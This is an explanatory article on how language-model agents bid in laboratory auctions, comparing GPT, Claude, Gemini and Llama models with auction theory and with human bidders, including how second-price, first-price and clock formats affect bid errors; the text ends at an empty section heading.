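# How language model agents bid in auctions

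## What does an auction ask of a bidder, and how is a language model tested as one?

An auction is a sale in which the buyers' bids set the price. Governments use auctions to sell radio frequencies, auction houses use them to sell paintings, and websites use automated ones to sell advertising space. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Developers now build agents on such models to bid, set prices and negotiate, as *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) describes. Since about 2023, economists and computer scientists have tested language models in the same laboratory auctions long used to study people.

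A bidder has to choose a bid based on what the item is worth. The best bid depends on the rules of the auction and on what the bidder knows.

### Three formats and one painting

Klemperer's (1999) survey of auction theory lists four basic types of auction, three of which matter most here. In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A second-price auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in steps and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. The fourth type, the descending auction used in Dutch flower markets, puts a bidder in the same position as a first-price auction, because the bidder must choose a price before learning anything about the rivals.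 Sellers can also offer several items at once and accept bids on packages, which creates further difficulties.

Suppose three people want the same painting. It is worth 40 to Ana, 30 to Ben and 20 to Cleo, and each knows only their own value. The winner's profit is the painting's value to them minus the price. The losers get nothing and pay nothing.

In the second-price auction, if all three bid exactly their values, Ana wins, pays Ben's 30 and makes a profit of 10. She cannot do better. If she bid 35 or 60, she would still win and pay 30, because Ben's bid sets the price. If she bid 25, she would lose to Ben and make no profit. Ben makes nothing by bidding 30, but he cannot do better either, because to win he would have to bid more than 40 and then pay 40 for a painting worth 30 to him.

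The same reasoning works for any numbers. Call the highest rival bid p. Bidding something other than your value changes the result only when p falls between your bid and your value. In that case, you win at a loss if you bid above your value and miss a profit if you bid below it. Truthful bidding, or bidding exactly your value, avoids both mistakes, and you can do it without knowing p. It is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other whatever the rivals do. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, state the core of this reasoning in one line of a prompt: "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay."

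Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed setting the price at the second-highest bid, and the format is often called a Vickrey auction. Rosato and Tymula (2024), in *A novel experimental test of truthful bidding in second-price auctions*, point out that the argument for truthful bidding holds for any number of bidders, any attitude to risk and any distribution of values.

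The ascending clock gives the same result. The price starts at zero and rises. Cleo drops out at 20, Ben drops out at 30, and Ana wins at 30. According to the economist Lucking-Reiley, Vickrey showed that the dominant strategy here is to stay until the price reaches your value and then drop out. At each step, Ana only has to check whether the price is still below 40, without guessing what Ben might bid.

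A first-price auction is harder. If Ana bids 40, she wins a painting worth 40 to her and pays 40, so her profit is zero. To make a profit, a first-price bidder must shade, or bid below value. If Ana knew the others' values and expected them to bid those values, she would bid a cent over 30. But she does not know their values, and each dollar she takes off her bid raises her profit if she wins but lowers her chance of winning.

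Theorists resolve this with the equilibrium bid, which is best for each bidder when all the others follow the same rule. For three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a known maximum, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of the bidder's value.

| Bidder | Value | Second-price bid | Ascending clock | First-price equilibrium bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 40 | stays, wins | 26.67 |
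| Ben | 30 | 30 | leaves at 30 | 20.00 |
| Cleo | 20 | 20 | leaves at 20 | 13.33 |
| Price paid | | 30 | 30 | 26.67 |

The seller of this painting earns less under first-price rules only because of the three values in this example. If each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 49, both sealed formats bring in 24.50 on average. But whatever the values are, the formats differ in what a bidder needs to know. Ana can bid perfectly in a second-price auction while knowing nothing about Ben and Cleo. In a first-price auction, she needs to know how many rivals she has, what range their values come from, and something about how they bid.

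### Private and common values

The painting had a private value for each bidder. Ana knew what it was worth to her, and nothing the other bidders knew would have changed that. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where your enjoyment does not depend on what anyone else would pay.

An item has a common value when it is worth the same to all bidders but each can only estimate that worth from a noisy signal. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the volume of minerals under a piece of land as one example. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high. A winner who overlooks this pays too much and loses money, which is called the winner's curse. Bidders can avoid it by bidding below their own estimates, by an amount that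 depends on the number of rivals.

### Why researchers chose auctions

A simple auction has a single right answer, unlike most tasks that people give to language models, and a researcher can calculate it to the cent before the model replies. Economists also have decades of results on how people bid in the same auctions, so they can compare a model with both the theory and human bidders.

Experiments with human bidders usually assign each person a value for the item, because otherwise the researcher has to guess it. If an experimenter gives someone a voucher that pays out 14 dollars, the voucher is worth 14 dollars to that person, and any other bid in a second-price auction is a mistake. Rosato and Tymula ran auctions with and without assigned values with 78 participants at the University of Sydney in 2019, and paid them according to the results. In the voucher auction, 40% bid exactly the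 voucher's value. The same people also bid for a university travel mug, some of them before the voucher auction. They bid in pairs in both auctions. To estimate what the mug was worth to each person, Rosato and Tymula offered a series of choices between buying it at a fixed price and taking various sums of money. By that measure, only 13% bid what the mug was worth to them, while 50% bid too little and 37% too much.

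People often miss the dominant strategy, and whether they tend to bid too high or too low is less settled than summaries suggest. The best-known laboratory study of the format, by John Kagel and Dan Levin in 1993, found 67% of bids above value and 6% below. Many comparisons between people and language models use that overbidding as the human pattern.

### One auction, step by step

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; current version September 2026) is now the clearest example of the standard experiment. Each auction has three bidders, all copies of the same model.

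First a program draws the values at random. In the private-value auctions, each bidder gets a number between 0 and 49, independently of the others. In a second setting, each bidder's value is the sum of a part between 0 and 29 that all bidders share and a personal part between 0 and 20. Bidders learn only their own total, so a bidder with a high value has some reason to expect that the rivals' values are high too. In the common-value auctions, the item is worth the same amount to everyone, between 20 and 29, and each bidder sees that amount plus an error of up to 20 in either direction. The prompt includes these ranges, so a bidder who sees 45 could work out that the item is worth between 25 and 29.

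Then each copy of the model gets its own prompt. The prompt contains a name ("Bidder Andy"), the rivals' names, the rules in a few sentences, the bidder's value or signal, and the instruction "Your top priority is to place a bid that maximizes your expected profit." The three prompts go out separately and in parallel, so no bidder sees another's answer. The model must reply in two marked parts, a plan of at most 100 words and then its bid as a number. A program reads the bids, picks the winner, applies the payment rule and computes the profits. The next auction starts from scratch with new values.

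The clock version takes many more exchanges. The price starts at zero and rises in steps of 0.50, and at each price the program asks every remaining bidder whether to stay. A bidder with a value of 40 may have to answer eighty such questions. In the open version of the clock, but not the closed one, bidders learn when a rival leaves.

Shah and colleagues tested five models. GPT-4o (August 2024), Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) are large models that answer without extended reasoning. GPT-5 mini (August 2025) is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Llama 3 8B is a small model that anyone can download. By late 2026 all five are old, and results on them are a poor guide to what the newest models do. Zhu and colleagues, who use nearly the same set-up, chose older models on purpose because they wanted bidders that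 make enough errors to study. When they also ran GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in second-price auctions, the average bid under the standard rules was 3 cents away from the bidder's true value.

Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o for less than $400, compared with roughly $15,000 for a similar study with people. But a thousand bids may contain far fewer than a thousand separate observations, because a model given the same value and instructions often produces the same text and bid again. Zhu and colleagues found that about 40% of the written plans in their sealed-bid auctions were exact duplicates.

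### Where the procedure can go wrong

Some of the worst errors have come from misreading the bid. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran 30 auctions with each of two Llama models, under rules that make truthful bidding the best choice. In the first run, Llama 4 Scout appeared to bid untruthfully because the program took the first number in each reply as the bid, and the model had begun by numbering the steps of its reasoning. With the program corrected, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its value of 90 in all 30 auctions. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one of 30, with bids from 75 to 100. The item still went to the right bidder every time with both models, so checking only who won would have shown no difference between them.

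In Shah and colleagues' clock auctions, GPT-5 mini stated the dominant strategy without going through the price steps, so the program recorded no bids. Claude 3.5 Haiku left only two usable bids in the closed clock auction, and Gemini 2.0 Flash left only two in the open one. The format causes part of the shortage, because the winner never leaves and so never reveals the price at which it would have left. An early version of Zhu and colleagues' analysis matched clock exits to the wrong bidders, which made the newer models' errors look about ten times larger than they were.

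Before it bids, a model writes a short explanation, its stated plan. When a plan in Zhu and colleagues' data named a dollar amount, the bid nearly always matched it, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 for the four older models. But a plan that ends in "I will bid 33" may not show how the model arrived at 33. Zhu and colleagues treat the plans as model output and do not claim that they record the model's computation.

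### Scoring the bids

To compare formats, Shah and colleagues use one measure, which appears in the papers as SMAD and here as the scaled bid error. It is the average distance between the actual and the theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid:

scaled bid error = 100 × (average of |bid − theoretical bid|) ÷ (average theoretical bid)

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo value an item at 40, 30 and 20 and bid 36, 30 and 23 in a second-price auction. The theoretical bids equal their values, so their bids are off by 4, 0 and 3, or 2.33 on average. Dividing that by the average theoretical bid of 30 gives a scaled bid error of 7.8%. In a first-price auction, the theoretical bids would be 26.67, 20 and 13.33, so the same bids would be off by 9.67 on average and the error would be 48.3%.

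The error measure uses absolute distances, so it counts Ana's underbid and Cleo's overbid alike. Shah and colleagues report the direction of errors separately, leaving out bids within 2% of the theoretical one. The error also doesn't measure lost money. In the second-price case, the 7.8% error costs nobody anything, because Ana still wins and pays 30, as she would if everyone had bid truthfully.

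Comparisons with people need even more caution. Published studies seldom include individual bids, so Shah and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the published summaries, then simulated human bids from it and scored them. The error was 5.6% for people in second-price auctions and 24.8% in first-price auctions. Shah and colleagues use these figures only to judge which format is harder, which is right because the score also depends on the size of the group. A first-price bidder who does not shade at all scores 50% against two rivals and 25% against four. The human first-price figure comes from groups of five, while the models bid in groups of three, so equal scores would not mean that people and models bid alike. For common-value auctions, Shah and colleagues use a different measure, based on profit, and compare it only among those auctions.

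### What a single prompt leaves out

People in laboratory auctions usually play many rounds and see the results, while the standard test gives a model one auction and no feedback. This difference seems to have mattered little for GPT-4o. Shah and colleagues let it play 15 rounds with a record of all past bids and profits, and its error in first-price auctions was 25.2% in both the first five and the last five rounds. In second-price auctions, its error rose from 12.8% to 14.5%, a change well within chance. They ran this check only on GPT-4o, and a stronger model might make better use of the record.

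The model also has nothing at stake. Rosato and Tymula's participants could lose part of the 25 Australian dollars they started with, while a language model is only told to maximise profit. More important for practical use, the prompt specifies the model's value for the item. An agent buying a mug for someone would first have to work out what the mug is worth to that person. The fall from 40% to 13% truthful bidding suggests that people find it harder to bid when they aren't given a value, although part of the drop may come from the difficulty of measuring what a mug is worth to someone.

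In Shah and colleagues' auctions, a model bids only against copies of itself. This does not affect the right bid in a second-price auction, but it can in a first-price one, where the equilibrium bid is sure to be best only if the other bidders also follow the equilibrium rule. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) suggests that the mix of opponents matters, though it studied sellers setting prices rather than bidders. It matched one language model agent, labelled P-R-1, against several kinds of rival. Prices stayed near the competitive level with some rivals and rose far above it with others. Each pairing had only two to six runs, enough to rank the kinds of rival but too few to trust the exact figures.

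The agents that companies deploy do more than bid in one auction with a known value. According to *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, an advertising agent must also weigh how to spread a budget over time, the brand's goals, and the advertiser's own notes. With these factors involved, nobody can calculate the right bid, so the agent can't be scored by how far its bids are from it.

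## Do they bid their true value in second-price auctions?

Older models mostly did not bid their true value, but newer ones nearly always do. In the private-value auctions that Shah and colleagues ran, GPT-5 mini bid almost exactly its value. The other four models missed theirs by an average of 70 cents to 13 dollars, depending on the model.

| Bidder | Bids scored | Scaled bid error | Average miss | Direction of the errors |
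|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 87 | 0.2% | $0.05 | only one bid clearly off |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 87 | 3.0% | $0.70 | all too low |
| People (reconstructed) | – | 5.6% | – | 92% too high |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 270 | 8.7% | $2.10 | 81% too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 90 | 9.7% | $2.40 | about two-thirds too high |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 90 | 54.9% | $13 | 94% too low |

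The average value is $24.50, so a scaled bid error of 10% means a typical bid is off from the bidder's value by about $2.45. The last column leaves out bids within 2% of the value.

The error for people could be anywhere from 4.5% to 6.8%, and none of the five models falls in that range. Gemini 2.0 Flash bid closer to its value than people do, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid further from it. It is unclear which of those two has the larger error. In a separate batch of second-price auctions under the standard description, GPT-4o had an error of 11.8%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 8.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.0%.

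Llama 3 8B did worse than a bidder that ignores its own value and always bids 24.50, which would have an error of about 50%. Small models don't always bid this badly. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, where the winner's value was always 90, the winning bids of Llama 3.1 8B were about a dollar off on average with a standard deviation of 5.43, so the typical miss was 6% of the value or less. The two tests used different prompts, values and model versions, any of which could explain the gap.

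### Most models bid too low, and people bid too high

When people in John Kagel and Dan Levin's experiment didn't bid their true value, they bid too high about 92% of the time. Most of the models in the table tended to bid too low when they missed their value. GPT-4o bid within 2% of its value 31% of the time, and four out of five of its other bids were too low. Whenever Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly missed its value, it bid too low.

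Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to be an exception only in some auctions. When the bidders' values share a common part, truthful bidding is still the dominant strategy and people still mostly overbid, but Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to mostly underbidding, with 70% of its misses too low. When Zhu and colleagues ran the model again with independent values, its average bid was 49 cents below value. Individual bids missed by about two dollars, so the average was small because large errors in both directions partly cancelled out. The other models' errors in that test were more one-sided. On average, Gemini 2.0 Flash bid $1.63 below value, GPT-4o $3.28 below, and Gemma 3 27B $5.27 below.

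A seller who simulated a second-price auction with GPT-4o as a cheap stand-in for human bidders would see prices below the bidders' values, and would probably underestimate the revenue from real bidders. Shah and colleagues advise against using simulated bidders to predict the size or direction of human errors.

### The plans behind the errors

Zhu and colleagues collected 21,990 stated plans from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Of these, 14,073 come from sealed second-price auctions, some under the standard rules and some under reworded ones. A program searched each plan for eighteen kinds of phrase and assigned it one main line of reasoning.

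The most common plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit. With a value of 34, GPT-4o wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win," and bid 33.90. In a second-price auction, unlike a first-price one, the lower bid doesn't change the price GPT-4o pays if it wins, and it makes GPT-4o lose the item whenever the best rival bid falls between 33.90 and 34. Bidding below value to keep a profit was the main reasoning in 63% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's plans, 38% of GPT-4o's and 37% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's, but only 2% of Gemma's.

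Trying to avoid overpaying led to nearly the same bids. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a value of 44, bid 43.90 "to avoid overbidding and risking a loss." But a bid of 44 can't lead to a loss either, since the winner never pays more than it bid. This reasoning was the most common in Gemma's plans (38%) and the second most common in GPT-4o's (28%).

Other plans started from a guess about rivals' bids. GPT-4o, with a value of 33, wrote "Assume others bid around $25–$30" and bid 31. If the highest rival bid had been 32, GPT-4o would have missed a profit of 1. The guess was unnecessary, because a bid of 33 does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

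Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes picked a convenient number. With a value of 17, it wrote "A good starting point is half my value" and bid 8.50.

When models bid too high, they usually planned to improve their odds of winning. GPT-4o, with a value of 14, bid 14.50 "to increase chances of winning." The extra 50 cents can only win auctions in which the price is above 14, and GPT-4o would lose money on those. Claude 3.5 Haiku used this kind of plan 30% of the time, which helps explain why so many of its bids were too high.

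These labels are rough. Zhu and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label 2,573 of the plans without seeing the bids. It agreed with the program on 43% of them with all ten labels, and on 64% when similar labels were merged. The two disagreed especially often on plans about overpaying, which Claude Haiku 4.5 often labeled as profit-margin plans. So it is safer to combine these two groups, which make up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's plans.

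Many plans mentioned the second-highest bid or the second price, but few stated the payment rule correctly. Under the standard rules, 51% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's plans and 39% of GPT-4o's mentioned one of these, but only 11% and 9% correctly stated that the winner pays the second-highest bid. Gemma mentioned one in 46% of its plans and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 10%, but neither ever stated the rule correctly. Claude 3.5 Haiku called the auction "first-price" in 19% of its plans, although the prompt had just explained the second-price rule. A model could apply the rule without repeating it, but GPT-4o wrote much the same plans in first-price auctions, where bidding below value is correct.

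The bids were close to the dollar amounts in the plans, differing on average by 28 cents for GPT-4o and Gemma, 40 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82 cents for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, they were $3.20 away from true value, so most of the error was already in the plans.

Apart from the amount it names, the wording of a plan only weakly predicts the size of the error. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the model and prompt version accounted for 17.6% of the variation in error size, and adding all eighteen kinds of phrase raised this to 25.1%.

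Plans that mentioned shading, the most common mistake, led to bids $1.84 below value on average. The 4,541 plans that did not tie the bid to the bidder's value in any way led to bids $4.84 below. Gemma wrote more than half of these. Three-quarters of Gemma's plans were of this kind, and they led to bids $6.05 below value.

### What a low bid costs

Bidding below value reduces a bidder's profit only when it changes who wins. Suppose a bidder with a value of 30 faces two rivals who bid truthfully, with values equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 49. In Zhu and colleagues' second-price auctions, GPT-4o bid 0.88 of its value on average, and at that ratio it would bid 26.40 here.

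The chance that both rivals bid below 30 is (30/49)², or 37.5%, and the chance that both bid below 26.40 is (26.4/49)², or 29.0%. So bidding 26.40 instead of 30 loses an item that a truthful bid would have won in 8.5% of auctions. The missed profit in those auctions is between 0 and 3.60 and averages 1.76, which comes to about 15 cents per auction over all auctions. Truthful bidding earns 3.75 on average, so the low bid gives up about 4% of the expected profit.

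The same calculation works for other values. With a value of v and a bid of b, the expected profit against these two rivals is

expected profit = (2 ÷ 49²) × (v × b² ÷ 2 − b³ ÷ 3)

A bidder that bids a fraction s below its value therefore loses s² × (3 − 2s) of the profit, whatever that value is. When s is 0.12, the loss is 0.0144 × 2.76, or 4.0%. Small errors cost very little because s is squared. A bidder that bids a fraction s above its value loses s² × (3 + 2s) of the profit, as long as the bid stays below 49.

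Applied to the five plans quoted above, the formulas give very different costs.

| Plan | Model | Value | Bid | Expected profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a profit margin | GPT-4o | 34 | 33.90 | less than 0.01% |
| Avoid overpaying | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44 | 43.90 | less than 0.01% |
| Guess the rivals' bids | GPT-4o | 33 | 31 | 1.1% |
| Pick a convenient number | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17 | 8.50 | 50% |
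| Raise the chance of winning | GPT-4o | 14 | 14.50 | 0.4% |

Agents that plan to keep a margin or avoid overpaying misunderstand the second-price rule. Bidding 10 cents below their value barely lowers their expected profit, but bidding half their value cuts it in half.

Underbidding loses a larger share of expected profit when there are more rivals, because the best rival bid is more likely to fall just below the bidder's value. A bid 12% below that value gives up 11% of the expected profit against four truthful rivals and 34% against nine, though the total expected profit is smaller with more rivals.

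When all three bidders shade their bids to 0.88 of their values, the same bidder wins as under truthful bidding, but the average price falls from 24.50 to 21.56, and the seller loses the difference to the winner. Each bidder would earn more by bidding truthfully while the others shade, so none has a reason to stay at 0.88. If one bidder overbids while another underbids, as copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku may well do, the item can go to a bidder who values it less than another does.

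### The newer models

The four newer models that Zhu and colleagues tested missed by only 3 cents on average under the standard rules, about a hundredth of the older models' $3.20. Nearly all of that came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed by 12 cents on average. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 bid their exact values, as Llama 4 Scout did in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*

Many of the newer models' plans also contained a formal argument that truthful bidding is the dominant strategy, going through what happens if the bidder bids too high or too low. GPT-5 relied mainly on this argument in 55% of its second-price plans, GPT-5 mini in 36%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 43% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 12%. The share was at most 1.2% for the older models. Many of the newer models' other plans simply stated that bidding one's value is best.

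Correct bids do not seem to depend on a written proof. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini made no errors whether or not their plans included one, and Claude Sonnet 5 made its errors while writing proofs. In 145 plans, most of them under one rewording of the rules, it correctly derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, then used it in a second-price auction. Those bids were $8.81 too low on average, close to a third of the average value, which is the share the first-price formula subtracts with three bidders.

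One possible reason is that the models recognise the auction and recall the textbook answer, which they will have seen many times in training. If the description leads a model to recognise the wrong auction, it will give the textbook answer for that auction instead. The experiments can't separate recall from reasoning, because both produce a truthful bid when the rules are familiar. The distinction makes no difference to someone who uses a model to bid in an ordinary second-price auction, but it would matter in an auction with unusual rules, where there is no textbook answer to recall.

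There is less evidence on later models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games, among them a second-price auction. The auctions ran for fifteen rounds, and the models could see what had happened in earlier rounds. Affonso concludes that the models bid close to their true value in the second-price auction.

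That agrees with the results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but it is less precise. The nine strongest models played only one trial against each of a few fixed strategies, which is too little to measure small errors. The conclusion also covers much weaker models, such as GPT-4o Mini, so "approximate" probably allows errors of several percent. Affonso found far larger differences between models in games where they chose whether to cooperate. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Models that bid similarly well in a second-price auction may therefore behave very differently in a negotiation.

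### When the bidder has to work out its own value

In all these auctions, the prompt gave the model its value for the item. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested a case where the bidder has to estimate that value. It used 93 software-repair tasks and six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Before attempting a task, each model estimated its chance of success in one attempt and how much text it would need to process, which determines its costs.

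The auction here was for a job, so the model was a seller and a lower bid was more likely to win. A formula turned the model's estimates into the lowest price at which it would break even:

break-even price = (cost + $2 × chance of failure) ÷ chance of success

The $2 is a penalty for failing. A computer then drew a random maximum price between $0 and $1, and if the model's bid was below it, the model got the job at that price. The bid affects whether the model wins but not the price it is paid, so bidding its true break-even price is a dominant strategy, as bidding one's value is for a buyer in a second-price auction.

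GPT-5.2 underestimated its own ability, putting its chance of success at 63.2% on average when it succeeded 80.6% of the time. Leaving out its running costs, the formula gives a break-even price of $1.16 at a 63.2% chance of success and $0.48 at 80.6%. The maximum price was never above $1, so a bid of $1.16 could not win. GPT-5.2's estimates varied from task to task, so it did win some of the simulated auctions, but only 5.4%. It earned less than one cent per task, while a bidder that knew in advance which tasks GPT-5.2 would solve would have earned 38.5 cents.

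No real bidder could know that, so 38.5 cents is an upper limit and not a fair target. The models also erred in different directions. Gemini 3 Pro was overconfident, estimating a 92.9% chance of success and achieving 80.6%. It won 84.6% of its auctions and earned 30 cents per task, the most of the six. Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly underconfident and estimated its chances much more accurately, at 76.5% against 80.6%, but earned only 8 cents per task.

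The formula set the models' bids in this test, so GPT-5.2's low profits came from its poor estimates, not from misunderstanding the auction. Fradkin and Krishnan then gave the models a summary of their own past results on other tasks, including how often they had succeeded and how confident they had been. The forecasts improved, but the average profit stayed at about 8 cents per task.

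## Do a rising price or a better explanation improve their bids?

Older models mostly bid too low in second-price auctions, and many of their plans would have suited a first-price auction. A seller could switch to a rising price, so that bidders answer a series of easy questions instead of naming one number, or keep the sealed bid and explain the rules better. Both changes helped the older models. The newer models already made almost no errors, and a seemingly harmless change of wording made one of them much worse.

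### Why a rising price is easier to get right

In theory, the sealed-bid second-price auction and the ascending clock are the same, because choosing when to leave the clock amounts to choosing a bid, but people play them differently. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes a 1987 experiment by John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin in which people played one of the formats 30 times. In the ascending auctions, the price ended at the second-highest value, as theory predicts, 76% of the time. In the sealed-bid auctions, that happened at most 20% of the time, and 30 rounds of practice did not solve the problem.

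Li (2017) offered an explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. An auction is strategy-proof if truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. It is obviously strategy-proof if, wherever a bidder could first depart from truthful bidding, the worst outcome of continuing is also at least as good as the best outcome of departing. A bidder who can make that comparison doesn't have to think through what rivals might do.

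Suppose Ana, who values the painting at 40, is considering a sealed bid of 50. The worst outcome of bidding 40 is that she loses and makes nothing, while the best outcome of bidding 50 is that her rivals bid almost nothing and she makes nearly 40. Comparing the worst with the best therefore doesn't favour the truthful bid. She has to consider each possible highest rival bid to see that bidding 50 changes the result only when that bid is between 40 and 50, in which case she wins at a loss. A bidder who doesn't consider these cases separately may see only that a higher bid wins more often.

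Ana is now in a clock auction, and the price is 30. If she plans to stay until 40, she will either win for less than 40 or leave with nothing. Leaving now guarantees that she gets nothing, so staying can't be worse. Once the price reaches 41, if she stays, she can only win at a loss or leave later with nothing.

| Ana's choice | Worst result of the truthful strategy | Best result of departing from it |
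|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid of 40, or of 50 | 0 | nearly 40 |
| Clock at 30: stay, or leave | 0 | 0 |
| Clock at 41: leave, or stay | 0 | 0 |

The comparison works even for a bidder who can't see how the auctioneer sets the next price. Li's example is a 2017 US sale of radio spectrum, in which the Federal Communications Commission first paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights. It made each station a series of falling offers, using software that had to solve the very hard problem of fitting the remaining stations onto channels without interference. Most stations could not have checked that software, but each could see that it should quit once the offer fell below what staying on the air was worth.

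Later experiments support the clock's advantage but cast doubt on Li's explanation for it. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) had some participants submit a sealed bid and then watch the price rise while their bid was carried out automatically. By Li's test this is no easier than an ordinary sealed bid, because participants have already bid. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) reports that watching the clock still removed about half of the difference between the sealed auction and the full clock. Letting people decide at each price, the feature that makes the clock obviously strategy-proof, removed another 12%, which may be due to chance. Seeing rivals leave accounted for almost 40%.

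Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, conclude that people don't look for a dominant strategy and have to discover it through feedback. Zhang offers another explanation, that the clock helps because it makes people compare neighbouring bids. When the price is 30, Ana's choice between leaving now and staying one more step matters only if her last rival leaves at that moment, in which case she would win for 30 by staying. Answering an easy question like this at each step keeps her in the auction until the price reaches 40.

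Experiments with language models can rule out part of this. In the main tests, each model plays single auctions without seeing the results of earlier ones, so it cannot learn over many rounds as people do. In the closed clock, it also doesn't see rivals leave.

### What the clock did for the models

Zhu and colleagues tested four models in the sealed second-price auction and the closed clock auction, with three bidders and independent values from 0 to 49. Each figure is the average bid minus the bidder's value, with the leaving price counted as the bid in the clock auction.

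| Model | Sealed bid | Closed clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | –$0.50 | –$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | –$1.60 | –$1.20 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | –$3.30 | –$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | –$5.30 | –$0.30 |

The clock helped most where the errors were largest, and it eliminated most of the $10 to $20 errors seen in sealed bids. High and low errors can cancel in averages like these, but the typical error under the clock was also small. Depending on the model, losing bidders dropped out an average of 33 cents to $1.16 from their value, and none stayed in much past it.

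Part of the gain may arise because a clock auction records a leaving price only for bidders who leave, and they usually have the lower values. With three values between 0 and 49, the two losers' values average 18.4, while all three bidders' values average 24.5. If the clock averages leave out the winners, a model that always bids the same fraction of its value would have a 25% smaller average shortfall in dollars without bidding any better. GPT-4o's average shortfall fell by about 85% and Gemma's by about 94%, so this effect explains little of their improvement. It could explain all of the 25% fall in Gemini 2.0 Flash's shortfall.

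Gemini 2.0 Flash also still underbid somewhat in the clock auction. With a value of 34, it planned to leave when the price reached 33.50, one step too early.

Shah and colleagues ran both kinds of clock auction in the setting where bidders' values share a common part. The table shows scaled bid errors. For the clock auctions, it also gives the number of usable bids in brackets.

| Bidder | Sealed bid | Open clock | Closed clock |
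|---|---|---|---|
| People (reconstructed) | 9.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 0.8% (106) | 0.5% (114) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.6% | 5.7% (46) | too few (2) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | too few (2) | 1.3% (46) |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.4% | none | none |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.1% | 104% (8) | 67% (2) |

Only GPT-4o has solid data for both clocks, and its error almost disappears in both. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each had enough bids to count in only one clock, and each improved there. Gemini's gain here is too large to be an artefact of missing winners, so the evidence on that model is mixed. Llama 3 8B's eight bids weakly suggest that the clock doesn't help a model that can hardly play at all.

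GPT-5 mini had little to gain because its sealed bids were already close to perfect. In every run it stated the right strategy but never completed the price steps. In a real clock auction, an agent that announces its limit instead of answering yes or no has not bid. Software could convert the limit into yes-or-no answers, but the auction would then be a sealed-bid auction again.

Under the standard rules, Claude Sonnet 5 had bid its exact value in sealed auctions, but on Zhu and colleagues' clock it missed by 49 cents on average, about one price step, and by $2.12 when the prompt described values with a shared part. So the clock is a remedy for weaker bidders, and it takes up to a hundred questions per bidder when values go up to 49 and the price rises in steps of 50 cents.

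### Describing the sealed bid as a clock

Asking a model dozens of questions is slow, and many sellers can't change their auction format, so Shah and colleagues tested changing only the description. The prompt told bidders that after the sealed bids came in, a simulated clock would start at zero and each bidder would drop out automatically when the price reached its bid. The rules for winning and paying stayed the same.

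GPT-4o's scaled bid error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26.3% to 13.5%. GPT-4o's error fell by about half, a gain similar to the one people got from watching a clock carry out their bids. But its error fell below 1% when it answered at every price, so the questions themselves seem to help GPT-4o more than they helped people. The two tests used different batches of auctions, so this comparison is rough.

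Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell only slightly, from 8.1% to 7.1%, and the share of its bids within 2% of value dropped from 28% to 7%. It stopped overbidding and began to bid slightly too low almost every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. Shah and colleagues point out that Gemini started closest to truthful bidding and so had the least room to improve. That would explain why it didn't improve, but not why its error nearly doubled.

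### Explaining the rules better

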